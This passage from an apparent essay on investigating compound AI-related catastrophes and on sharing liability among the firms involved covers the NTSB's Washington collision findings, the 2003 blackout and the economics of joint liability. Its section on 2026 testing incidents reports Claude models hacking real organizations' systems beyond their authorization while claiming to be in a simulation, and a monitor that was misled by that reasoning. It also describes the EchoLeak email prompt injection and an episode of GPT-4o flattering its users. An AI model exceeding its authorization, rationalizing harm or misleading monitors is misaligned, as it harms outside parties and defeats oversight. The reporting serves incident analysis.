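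This rule gives companies less to fear from a critical report and stops jurors from treating the Board's opinion as a verdict. The facts remain available, because the Board's regulations let lawyers use its investigators' separate factual reports and the Board publishes its evidence. The public docket on the collision near Washington has more than 19,000 pages.

Congress requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. The probable cause can include several failures, and the Board usually adds a list of contributing factors, which rank lower. Annex 13 defines its terms more exactly. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and a contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

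That second definition is much broader than the but-for test. It covers an AI system that made a blackout more likely, even if nobody can prove that the blackout would not have happened without it. The families in the English care-home case lost because adding to a risk is not the same as causing a harm. Investigators have less reason to insist on that distinction, since removing a source of risk makes future accidents less likely, whether or not the last one would have happened anyway.

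### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the Board's account of the last few minutes before the collision. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route that ran close to the approach to runway 33. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's pilots to land on that runway instead of the main one. He later told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. Five aircraft were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's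 instructor pilot reported having the jet in sight, and the controller agreed to the pilot's request for visual separation, which meant the crew would watch the jet and keep clear of it.

About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic alert, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of that instruction. The instructor again reported having the jet in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit on that part of the route.

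In January 2026, the Board sorted the failures into several grades, placing first those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs the controllers.

| Grade | What the Board included |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The FAA put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review its routes and data, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation. |
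| "Also causal" or "additional causal factors" | The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet. The tower team lost track of the situation under a high workload and had no process for assessing risks as they arose. The Army had not made sure that pilots knew about altimeter errors, so the crew flew too high. |
| Contributing factors | Alerting systems on both aircraft had limitations. Too many flights were arriving, partly because of how airlines scheduled them. The Army and the FAA had not fully put safety management systems into practice, and the FAA had not carried out earlier NTSB recommendations. Organizations did not share data effectively. |

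The route came first because it left almost no room for error. The NTSB had warned in March 2025 that a helicopter at the 200-foot limit could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33, so even a crew that obeyed the limit was in danger. According to Claims Journal (2026), a working group formed after a 2013 near miss in the same place had recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA had declined.

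The Board gives no formula for separating causes from contributing factors, and it placed the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in both categories. The probable cause includes the FAA's failure to reduce the risk of collision near the airport. The Board listed the failure to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast, as a contributing factor, although it had recommended the requirement 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

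The likely reason for the difference is that moving the route would have kept the aircraft apart, whereas the equipment would only have given the pilots a chance to avoid each other. That chance might have been good, since the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Another board could reasonably have called the lack of such a system a cause.

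The Board also ruled out some factors. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough people were on duty that night to split the work, so a staff shortage did not explain why one controller was handling both helicopters and planes. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, which attracted much attention after the crash. The Board found that this did not contribute, because radar was already tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast.

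This but-for reasoning rules out one missing safeguard as a cause partly because another was missing too. In court, such a finding could help a defendant escape liability. The Board could make that finding and still recommend that the armed services let crews switch on their transmitters in flight, because a safeguard that would have made no difference in one accident may prevent another.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to the report that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". The Board did not go that far in its findings, which list the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear among the causes. But it explained that failure by conditions the crew did not create, such as a route too close to the runway and a system that routinely relied on pilots' eyesight at night.

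### Three ways to map an accident

Investigators who look beyond the last human error need a method for deciding where else to look. Three of the best-known methods come from the psychologist James Reason and the engineers Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson.

James Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Some holes come from active failures, such as a pilot's mistake. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor training or a bad design, which can exist for years without doing harm. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. An investigator using this model lists the defences that should have stopped the accident, finds how each one failed, and traces each failure back to the conditions that allowed it.

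Rasmussen studied how pressure to save money and effort gradually moves an organization towards the limit of safe operation, often through decisions that each seem sensible to the people making them. His AcciMap is a diagram with a row for each level of a system, usually from government and regulators at the top, through company management and staff, to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The investigator places decisions and events in the rows and draws arrows from each to the ones it influenced.

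Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A system has constraints that somebody must enforce, for instance that aircraft must stay a safe distance apart. Controllers in this sense include pilots, managers and regulators as well as software. Each acts on a picture of the system and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. CAST, the method for investigating accidents with this model, has five steps:

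1. Describe the accident, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the structure of controllers and the feedback between them.
3. Ask of each controller why its actions, or its failure to act, seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual changes.
5. Recommend improvements.

The methods would describe the helicopter's altitude differently, though all three could draw on the same evidence.

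| Method | What it would record about the helicopter flying too high |
|---|---|
| Reason's layers | The altitude limit was one defence. The crew's climb above it was an active failure, and the Army's failure to teach them about altimeter errors was a latent condition. |
| AcciMap | Unclear FAA guidance on altitudes would appear near the top. Below it would come the Army's decisions about training and safety resources, then the crew's flying, then the altimeter's error. Arrows would link them. |
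| CAST | The crew probably believed they were lower than they were. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that crews routinely broke the limit and had no reason to correct them. |

Reason's picture is the easiest to understand, but it can suggest that the holes are independent. Near Washington, heavy traffic opened several of them. It overloaded the controller and, as Claims Journal reports, also gave controllers a reason to approve visual separation, because that left them with less to do. An AcciMap shows this kind of common cause better. CAST is best at explaining why competent people went along with a dangerous arrangement, but it takes more work and depends on knowing what they believed.

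None of these methods produces a percentage or sets a rule for where to stop. An investigator can nearly always add another level, from the crew to the Army and from the Army to Congress. In the heatwave case, an investigator using Reason's layers might record the faulty forecast as one failed defence and move on. An investigator using CAST would also have to ask what the developer had told the grid operator about conditions in which the forecast was unreliable, and so would be much less likely to overlook the developer.

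### The same collision in court

Rachel Crafton, whose husband Casey died on the jet, sued American Airlines, its subsidiary PSA Airlines and the US government. In its December 2025 answer, about six weeks before the Board decided on the probable cause, the United States (2025) admitted that it owed the plaintiffs a duty of care, breached it and proximately caused the accident. But it called itself liable "among other tortfeasors", meaning other wrongdoers, and left the amount to be apportioned among them.

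The government's admissions do not follow the Board's ranking. Republic World (2025) reports that the government admitted a controller had not complied with an FAA order, but the Board ranked the tower team's performance below the FAA's choice of route. This may be because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on officials' policy judgements, and the government could argue that deciding where helicopters should fly is one. The families may therefore be unable to recover damages for the failure the Board ranked first. In the same answer, according to the Miami Herald, the government said that the risk of a midair collision near the airport "cannot be reduced to zero".

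American Airlines denied that it should be in the case. Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* quotes the airline's argument that the families' proper claim is against the government. *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the airline also said it had fully complied with federal safety standards.

The Board listed airline scheduling as a contributing factor without singling out American. The Eno Center for Transportation explains that airlines clustered arrivals at the beginning and end of two-hour blocks, which left controllers with bursts of traffic. That finding was enough for the Board to recommend limits for every half-hour. The families would have to show, without citing the Board's report, that American in particular owed them a duty to schedule its flights differently, that it breached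 the duty, and that the breach helped cause this collision. According to The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*, the judge scheduled the trial for April 2027.

### The blackout of 2003

The best-known case of software contributing to an infrastructure disaster is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. Soon after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working and gave no sign that it had.

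Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The operators heard no alarms and thought their network was sound. Other companies and power plants phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators did not understand what the calls meant. Shortly after 4 o'clock another major line failed under the extra load, and within minutes the blackout had spread across the region.

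A joint US–Canadian task force published its final report in 2004 and put the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood the weaknesses of the network around Cleveland.
- FirstEnergy did not recognize that its network was deteriorating that afternoon.
- FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from its lines.
- The organizations that oversaw the wider grid did not give effective help. At one of them, an analyst had switched off the automatic mode of a monitoring program and forgotten to switch it back on.

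The alarm failure belongs in the group about FirstEnergy's awareness of its network. The task force listed the company's failure to prepare for a software fault as a cause, rather than the faulty code itself. FirstEnergy had no procedure for making sure that operators knew whether their tools were working, no effective way to test the tools after repairs, and no backup display. That afternoon, its computer staff restarted the system without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

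The task force treated physical conditions the same way. It said that the shortage of reactive power, which a grid needs to maintain its voltage, was an issue but not a cause, and that the causes lay in poor policies and management. General Electric, which had supplied the software, later traced the software's failure to a rare timing error. The task force's wording makes sense for prevention, because repairing that error protects only the users of one program, while every utility can install a backup display.

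An engineer could still argue that the alarm failure was a but-for cause. The task force thought that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the blackout from spreading. With working alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to decide on this after the first of the three lines failed. The software's lack of prominence in the official list therefore does not show that it made little difference.

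The developer in the heatwave case could benefit from the same approach. A report like this would mostly criticize the grid operator for trusting a forecast it could not check. That criticism might be fair, and it might also be the most useful part for other operators, but readers would learn little from it about whether the developer had been careless.

The Spanish government's 2025 report on that April's blackout in Spain and Portugal, Europe's largest in recent years, attributed it to excessive voltage that the grid had failed to control. The report did not name AI as a cause.

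### Investigating an AI agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident investigators' methods to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups.

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
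- **Contextual factors** come from the situation in which someone used it. They include an unclear task, tools with too much access, and false or malicious information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

Like a pilot's mistake, cognitive errors come closest to the harm, and they result from the other factors. A factor can belong to two groups. Ezell and colleagues care about whether the label helps someone find a remedy.

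How much investigators can establish depends on the evidence they can get.

| Evidence | What investigators can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public accounts | What harm occurred, and roughly how | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Activity logs | What the agent received, wrote and did at each step | Whether its written reasoning reflects what drove its actions |
| The same version of the model, with the same settings | How often it repeats the behaviour, and which changes prevent it | Which part of its training produced the behaviour |

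Ezell and colleagues illustrate the limits of public information with EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Outsiders could see that Microsoft's safeguards had not stopped this, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults may need different fixes, so outsiders also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

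Even a developer with full access to its model may not find the original cause of a problem. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. A developer can therefore have the same difficulty separating causes within one model that investigators have with a compound catastrophe.

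The evidence may also disappear. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or in settings where an incident would be more likely or more serious. Even this might not preserve the evidence of a slow catastrophe, in which an agent's error does no visible harm for months.

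### The 2026 testing incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to enter. They said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the tests, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its products.

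In Ezell and colleagues' framework, the open connection, the false statement about it and the missing limits are contextual factors. The models' misreading of the evidence and their decision to continue are cognitive errors. Whatever in the models' training made these errors likely is a system factor.

Anthropic's researchers restarted three of the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they were given, and observed what they did. No investigator could do this with the helicopter crew.

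| Model | How it treated signs that it was on the real internet | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not | Clearer evidence made no meaningful difference, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped | It continued the attack in most reruns |
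| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | It continued much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack |

Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

These experiments come close to applying the but-for test directly. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet, which makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause of all four. The effect of the false description of the setting is harder to judge and probably differed between models. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked authorization, so clearer instructions might well have stopped it. Mythos 5 continued even as the evidence against a simulation grew stronger, so its stated belief that nothing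 was real explains less of its behavior than it appears to.

The assessment also shows why investigators should not take a model's written reasoning at face value. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that answer, and that it should not have relied on their statements alone. When Anthropic tested a new automated monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor made a similar mistake, concluding from the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and that no real harm was occurring.

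Anthropic searched its training process for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. The bias had generally declined in its newer models, and adding more alignment training reduced it further. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this test.

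Homendy's statement on the Washington collision suggests how the NTSB might rank these causes. After the spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, the Board named the builder's failure to protect against a single human error causing a catastrophe as the probable cause, rather than the crew's error itself. By the same reasoning, the probable cause of the testing incidents would be that the people responsible set up tests in which one wrong setting could expose outsiders to attack. The models' behaviour would be an additional cause, because an open connection causes harm only if something misuses it.

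Another incident shows why investigators should look beyond the misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not have corrected the model's behaviour.

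### Does a no-blame inquiry let developers escape?

Supporters of no-blame inquiries argue that people who expect punishment hide what they know. The Washington collision gives this view some support. The NTSB found that managers in the FAA's air traffic organization had not encouraged open communication, and the Eno Center for Transportation reports that staff felt pressure not to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. In 2023, operators at the regional control centre proposed reducing the rate of arrivals, but the proposal never reached the right managers.

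Anthropic's disclosures are also encouraging. The company searched about 141,000 of its own records, and later about 481 million, and published a conclusion less favourable to its models than the one it gave in July. But it was facing public attention and possible legal action when it published, so the case does not show that immunity from blame led to the disclosure.

Critics can reply that attributing a disaster to "the system" makes it easy for everyone in the system to avoid responsibility. The NTSB also cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. It made 40 recommendations after two earlier airline crashes, and closed 13 of those addressed to the FAA as unacceptable because the agency had not acted. Funk (2026), in *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*, reports that by September 2026 the NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33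 recommendations it had made to the agency after the Washington collision.

The lawsuit over that collision is good evidence that a no-blame inquiry doesn't protect wrongdoers from liability. The government admitted liability before the Board finished its work, and the families still had access to the Board's public evidence. The inquiry and the lawsuit could proceed together because they had different purposes.

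Aviation has a regulator that can ground aircraft, detailed technical standards, and flight recorders that a company cannot easily withhold. By contrast, an AI developer may hold the only copies of the logs and the model. If the law made everything the developer shared with investigators confidential, victims could lose the evidence they need to prove that it was careless.

The better rule would protect the investigators' conclusions but not the underlying facts, as American law does for transport accidents. Developers would have to preserve logs and the relevant version of the model. Victims could obtain them through a court, with protection for trade secrets and information that could help attackers. Protection for individuals should also have limits. The FAA encourages people to disclose errors without fear of reprisal, but its guidance excludes intentional misconduct and gross negligence.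 The same protection should cover a developer's employee who reports a mistake, but not one who deletes the logs.

### Who would investigate

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of algorithms, including inquiries after serious failures, and he later proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The US government created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board showed that such a body can criticize a powerful company when it reported in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed hackers linked to China to read American officials' email. But it could not compel anyone to provide evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and the government dismissed all the members in January 2025.

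Much of the current system starts with reports from developers. The EU's AI Act, as Ezell and colleagues explain, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of its accompanying code of practice asked for a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers may not use the best methods of analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. The unpublished Pentagon review of the Minab strike shows a related problem, since the organization that investigated the attack had also carried it out.

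Anthropic has gone further by signing an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four testing incidents independently. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, so its investigators don't depend on that kind of promise.

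A new board that investigated only AI incidents could easily miss a compound catastrophe. The heatwave case would look at first like a power grid failure, so energy and health officials would start the inquiry. They might not ask about the forecasting system until its logs were gone. It would probably work better to give existing investigators a permanent team of AI specialists that can demand that a developer preserve its logs and model as soon as an inquiry opens. The team would still need the developer's engineers, who know the system best. The NTSB has long met the same need by letting manufacturers contribute technical experts to an investigation while keeping out their lawyers and insurers.

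## How rules for sharing liability change what a developer spends on prevention

Accident investigators can recommend a precaution, but they usually can't make a company pay for it. The prospect of liability can give the company a financial reason to pay, and the strength of that reason depends on how courts divide the loss.

### One precaution under six rules

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 million and happens only if two safeguards fail, first an AI developer's and then a grid operator's. The operator's safeguard fails with probability 0.2. The developer's fails with probability 0.5, but the developer can cut this to 0.1 by spending $30 million. If the failures are independent, the spending reduces the expected loss from $100 million (0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000 million) to $20 million (0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 million). This is worthwhile for society, because $30 million of spending avoids $80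 million of expected losses. A developer that cares only about money will spend the $30 million if doing so reduces its own expected liability by more than that amount.

| Rule | Expected liability without the precaution ($ million) | Expected liability with it ($ million) | Saving ($ million) | Does the developer spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | 100 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
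| Strict liability for a 25 per cent share | 25 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Only the last wrongdoer (the operator) pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Negligence, operator careful | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Negligence, operator also negligent, developer pays 25 per cent | 25 | 0 | 25 | No |
| Negligence, operator negligent and insolvent, joint and several liability | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |

A developer that is strictly liable for all the harm saves as much from a precaution as society does, so it makes the right choice. With a 25 per cent share, it pays the full cost of the precaution but gets only a quarter of the benefit. The precaution would save it money only if its share were above 37.5 per cent. Joint and several liability doesn't change this while the operator is solvent, because contribution claims leave each company paying its own share. If courts treat the operator's later failure as a superseding cause,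 the developer has no financial reason to prevent its own failure.

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If reasonable care means spending the $30 million, the developer compares that sum with its entire expected liability. That liability is $100 million if only the developer is negligent, but $25 million if the operator is also negligent and the developer expects to pay a quarter of the damages.

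### Why negligence can make both companies careful

If the operator can pay, two negligent companies will not both stay negligent for long. Suppose the operator could cut its failure probability from 0.2 to 0.1 for $5 million. The cost of precautions plus the expected loss would be $100 million if neither company acts, $55 million if only the operator does, $50 million if only the developer does, and $45 million if both do. A court that wanted the lowest total would require both precautions.

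If both companies are careless, their expected liabilities must add up to $100 million. Both would stay careless only if the developer expected to pay less than $30 million and the operator less than $5 million, which is impossible because those amounts total less than $35 million. With a 25–75 split, the operator spends $5 million on prevention to avoid an expected liability of $75 million. The developer is then the only negligent party and faces the whole expected loss, now $50 million, so it spends $30 million on prevention too.

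Landes and Posner (1980) first showed in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* that negligence with joint and several liability can lead every party to take efficient care. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) summarize their own proof that this is the only stable outcome if courts set the standard of care correctly and everyone can pay. Their example is two firms dumping waste at one landfill.

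They also found that several liability can prevent that result. Under their version, a careless firm pays in proportion to the waste it dumped, even if the other firm was careful, and the victim can't recover the rest. In the grid example, a court that assigned the AI failure a fixed 25 per cent of the harm would charge a careless developer an expected $12.5 million when the operator was careful, and the developer would not spend $30 million to avoid that. A court that divided the loss by fault would assign no share to a careful operator, so a careless developer would again be liable for the whole loss. Several liability therefore deters much less when courts divide harm by causal contribution than when they divide it by fault.

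The argument also fails, for a different reason, when the operator is insolvent. An insolvent operator has nothing to lose, so it skips even the $5 million precaution. The developer then spends on prevention under joint and several liability, because it bears the whole loss, but not under several liability, where it bears only a quarter. But Kornhauser and Revesz also describe a "domino" effect, in which a company that must cover an insolvent party's share owes more than it can pay and so behaves as if it were insolvent too. Neither rule therefore always deters better when assets are limited.

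### Why shares of 100 per cent are not enough

Under strict liability, companies are liable even if they were careful, so the two companies in the grid example always split the loss. Once the operator has taken its precaution, the developer's precaution saves $40 million in expected losses and costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile for the developer only if its share of the loss is above 75 per cent. The operator's precaution saves $10 million and costs $5 million, so the operator's share must be above 50 per cent. These shares add up to more than 125 per cent, so no split of the loss will make both companies take precautions.

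*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) identified the general version of this problem in teams whose members share what they produce. Border's (2004) notes of the same title give the proof in detail. Suppose every member of a team is working at the ideal level of effort, and then one slacks off enough to reduce output by $1. At that level, the last bit of work costs a member about as much as it produces, so slacking is worth about $1 to the slacker. To deter it, the team must cut the slacker's pay by at least $1. But nobody can see who slacked, so the team has to cut everyone's pay by that much. In a team of five, total pay must fall by at least $5 when output has fallen by only $1, which is impossible if the members always share exactly what they produce.

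The same holds for losses. Each contributor has the full incentive to prevent harm only if it pays for every extra dollar of harm, and several contributors can't each pay the full dollar if their payments must add up to one dollar. The proof assumes that contributors can adjust their effort by small amounts. When each has a single yes-or-no choice, a suitable split sometimes exists. If the operator's precaution cost $2 million instead of $5 million, the operator would need to bear just over 20 per cent of the loss, and a 78–22 split would work.

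A suitable split of liability is harder to find when there are more contributors. Dillbary's *Tortfest* (2013) illustrates the usual worry with four bystanders, any of whom could spend $60 to prevent an expected harm of $100. If each expects to pay a quarter of the damages, or $25, none of them acts. Kornhauser and Revesz found the same weakness at the landfill under strict liability. Each extra load of waste does more damage than the last, so a firm that dumps more also raises the other firm's bill but ignores that cost when deciding how much to dump.

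A negligence rule avoids Holmstrom's problem because courts look at what each company did as well as at the result. If a court could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, it could judge only the result, and the problem would return.

### Charging every contributor the full loss

One remedy is to let the total payments exceed the loss. After the catastrophe, the developer and the operator would each pay $1,000 million. The victims would receive $1,000 million and the state would keep the other $1,000 million. Taking precautions would then save the developer $40 million and the operator $10 million, so both would take them. Holmstrom argued that teams need an outsider to run an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a related rule, by Miceli and Segerson, under which each party pays for the extra damage it caused. In the grid example that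 is also $1,000 million each, because the loss would not have happened without both failures.

These payments are removal figures, like those in the heatwave case. They work as incentives because they add up to more than the harm, which also makes them unsuitable for dividing compensation.

The remedy would give the companies and the victims a reason to keep the state out. Facing a combined bill of $2,000 million, the companies could offer the victims $1,200 million for a quick private settlement, and both would gain at the state's expense. The state would therefore have to supervise settlements. It would also have to decide who counts as a contributor, which matters far more when each additional contributor is billed for the full loss. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, doubt that courts could do this when care is hard to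 observe, because they might be unable to prove that someone had been in a position to cause the harm.

Even careful companies would pay too much. If both take their precautions, the expected loss is $10 million, but each expects to pay that full amount, and the extra cost could close a business worth keeping. Rasmusen (1987) adds in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally produce the right effort when people dislike risk, as the owners of a small developer might.

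Cooter and Porat try to avoid the overcharging by making each participant liable only for everyone's "excessive" harm, meaning the harm above the level that would remain if all took proper care. If the rule leads everyone to take that care, nobody pays anything. This suits pollution, which regulators can measure every year. With catastrophes, the harm will be a little below the average expected under proper care in a year without one and far above it in a year with one, so careful companies would still face an enormous bill after bad luck.

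In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell recommends strict liability for collisions between self-driving cars, with the damages going to the state. In Shavell's model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks the same as if there were no liability at all. Most people would find it hard to accept that the damages should go to the state instead of the victim. Paying victims first and giving the state only the excess answers that objection, but brings back the temptation to settle privately.

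### Unknown probabilities and mistaken courts

All these results assume that the developer knows the probabilities. To value its precaution, it has to estimate how often the operator will fail. If its estimate is below 7.5 per cent, the precaution appears to save less than $30 million, and the developer won't pay for it even if it is liable for everything.

In a compound catastrophe, a developer will also misjudge the benefit of a precaution if it treats the failure of its own safeguard and the failure of the operator's as independent. Suppose the developer's safeguard fails only in extreme heat, when the operator's safeguard fails 40 per cent of the time. The precaution then saves $160 million, but a developer that used the operator's average failure rate would estimate $80 million.

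Such errors may not cancel out. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that the standard proofs assume rational, well-informed companies and courts that work properly. In frontier AI, Trout expects a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs money up front and partly benefits rivals. All three push spending on prevention below the efficient level.

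Courts' errors also weaken the incentive. If courts would hold the developer liable for the whole loss but trace the failure to it only 30 per cent of the time, the $30 million precaution saves it only $24 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Joint and several liability can partly offset this. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of losing. Each expects to pay $25 under several liability but $37.50 under joint and several liability, because a defendant that loses alone pays for both. In the grid example, those odds would raise the developer's saving from $20 million to $30 million, which equals the cost of the precaution.

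The opposite error is holding the developer liable for disasters its system had no part in. This makes the business less attractive but doesn't make the developer more careful, because it pays for those disasters whether or not it takes the precaution.

The standard of proof can remove the developer's incentive to spend on prevention. In the earlier example of a model that raised the risk of a pandemic from 1 to 1.5 per cent, a claim based only on statistics would fail, so liability would give the developer no reason to prevent the increase. Under proportional liability, the developer would pay a third of the loss whenever a pandemic occurred. Its expected payment would match the expected harm that the model added, because a third of 1.5 per cent is half a percentage point. However, the developer would pay something in every pandemic, including the two thirds that would have happened without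 the model. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) reviews the arguments for both rules.

### When either failure is enough

So far each safeguard has backed up the other. Economists call such precautions substitutes because more care by one party makes the other's care less valuable. If the operator's failure probability fell to 0.05, the developer's precaution would cost $30 million but prevent only $20 million of expected losses.

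Other systems fail if any part does. Carvell and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that crashes if one mechanic is careless. Precautions are then complements, meaning each is worth more when the other party is careful. If either failure alone caused the $1,000 million loss, the developer's precaution would be worth $380 million when the operator failed 5 per cent of the time, $320 million at 20 per cent and only $20 million at 95 per cent. Each company might then be careless because it expected the other to be.

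The but-for test does little to solve this problem. If both companies fail, neither is liable, as with the merged fires. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* lists this as one of three situations in which the test can produce counterintuitive results. The test works better when failures are rare, because a company that fails will usually be the only one that did and will have to pay.

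Carvell and colleagues compared liability rules for cases in which courts can't observe care directly and the two parties are otherwise alike. With joint and several liability, the party with money always takes too much care and the other too little. With an equal split, both take too little care if precautions are substitutes, too much if they are complements, and the right amount if the harms add up. They classify precautions as substitutes when two failures together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone. Compound catastrophes differ from ordinary disasters in the same way, so an equal split would tend to leave everyone too careless.

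### When blame falls on the nearest human

A developer may expect courts to blame whoever took the final step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current law exposes the person who approves an AI agent's final step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty component that caused the error.

This can do worse than weaken the incentive, because the developer may find it cheaper to shift the blame than to reduce the danger. Suppose the developer is strictly liable for whatever share of the loss a court assigns it, and it expects that share to be 50 per cent. Its expected liability is $50 million. The real precaution would lower its total cost to $40 million, made up of $30 million in spending and $10 million in remaining liability. But for $1 million, it could instead add a screen on which an employee of the operator must approve each forecast. The employee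 has no time to check anything, but the screen cuts the developer's expected share of the blame to 10 per cent and its total cost to $11 million. The developer buys the screen, and society's expected loss stays at $100 million. Adding the real precaution would then cost $30 million and save the developer only $8 million in liability, so it doesn't add it.

Jurors may not always be so easy to influence. Research that Nguyen and colleagues cite is mixed: in one experiment, people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, while in another they blamed automated drivers more. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment, participants put some fault on the AI itself in 40 and 37 per cent of answers about the two stories in which the company deploying it had helped cause the harm, but in only 16 and 10 per cent of answers about the other two. One participant gave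 an AI system 65 per cent of the fault for deleting a business's files and declined to blame the company separately. If jurors blame the machine most when a company is at fault, the company needs to be held responsible for the machine's share, or it will escape liability in the cases where deterrence matters most.

### Can the operator pay for the developer's precaution?

Even if only the operator is liable, the developer may still invest in prevention, because the operator can pay it to do so. The operator would save $80 million if the developer improved its safeguard, so it should be willing to pay the developer $30 million to do it. If the two can agree on a price and check the work, the developer will improve the safeguard whichever of them is liable.

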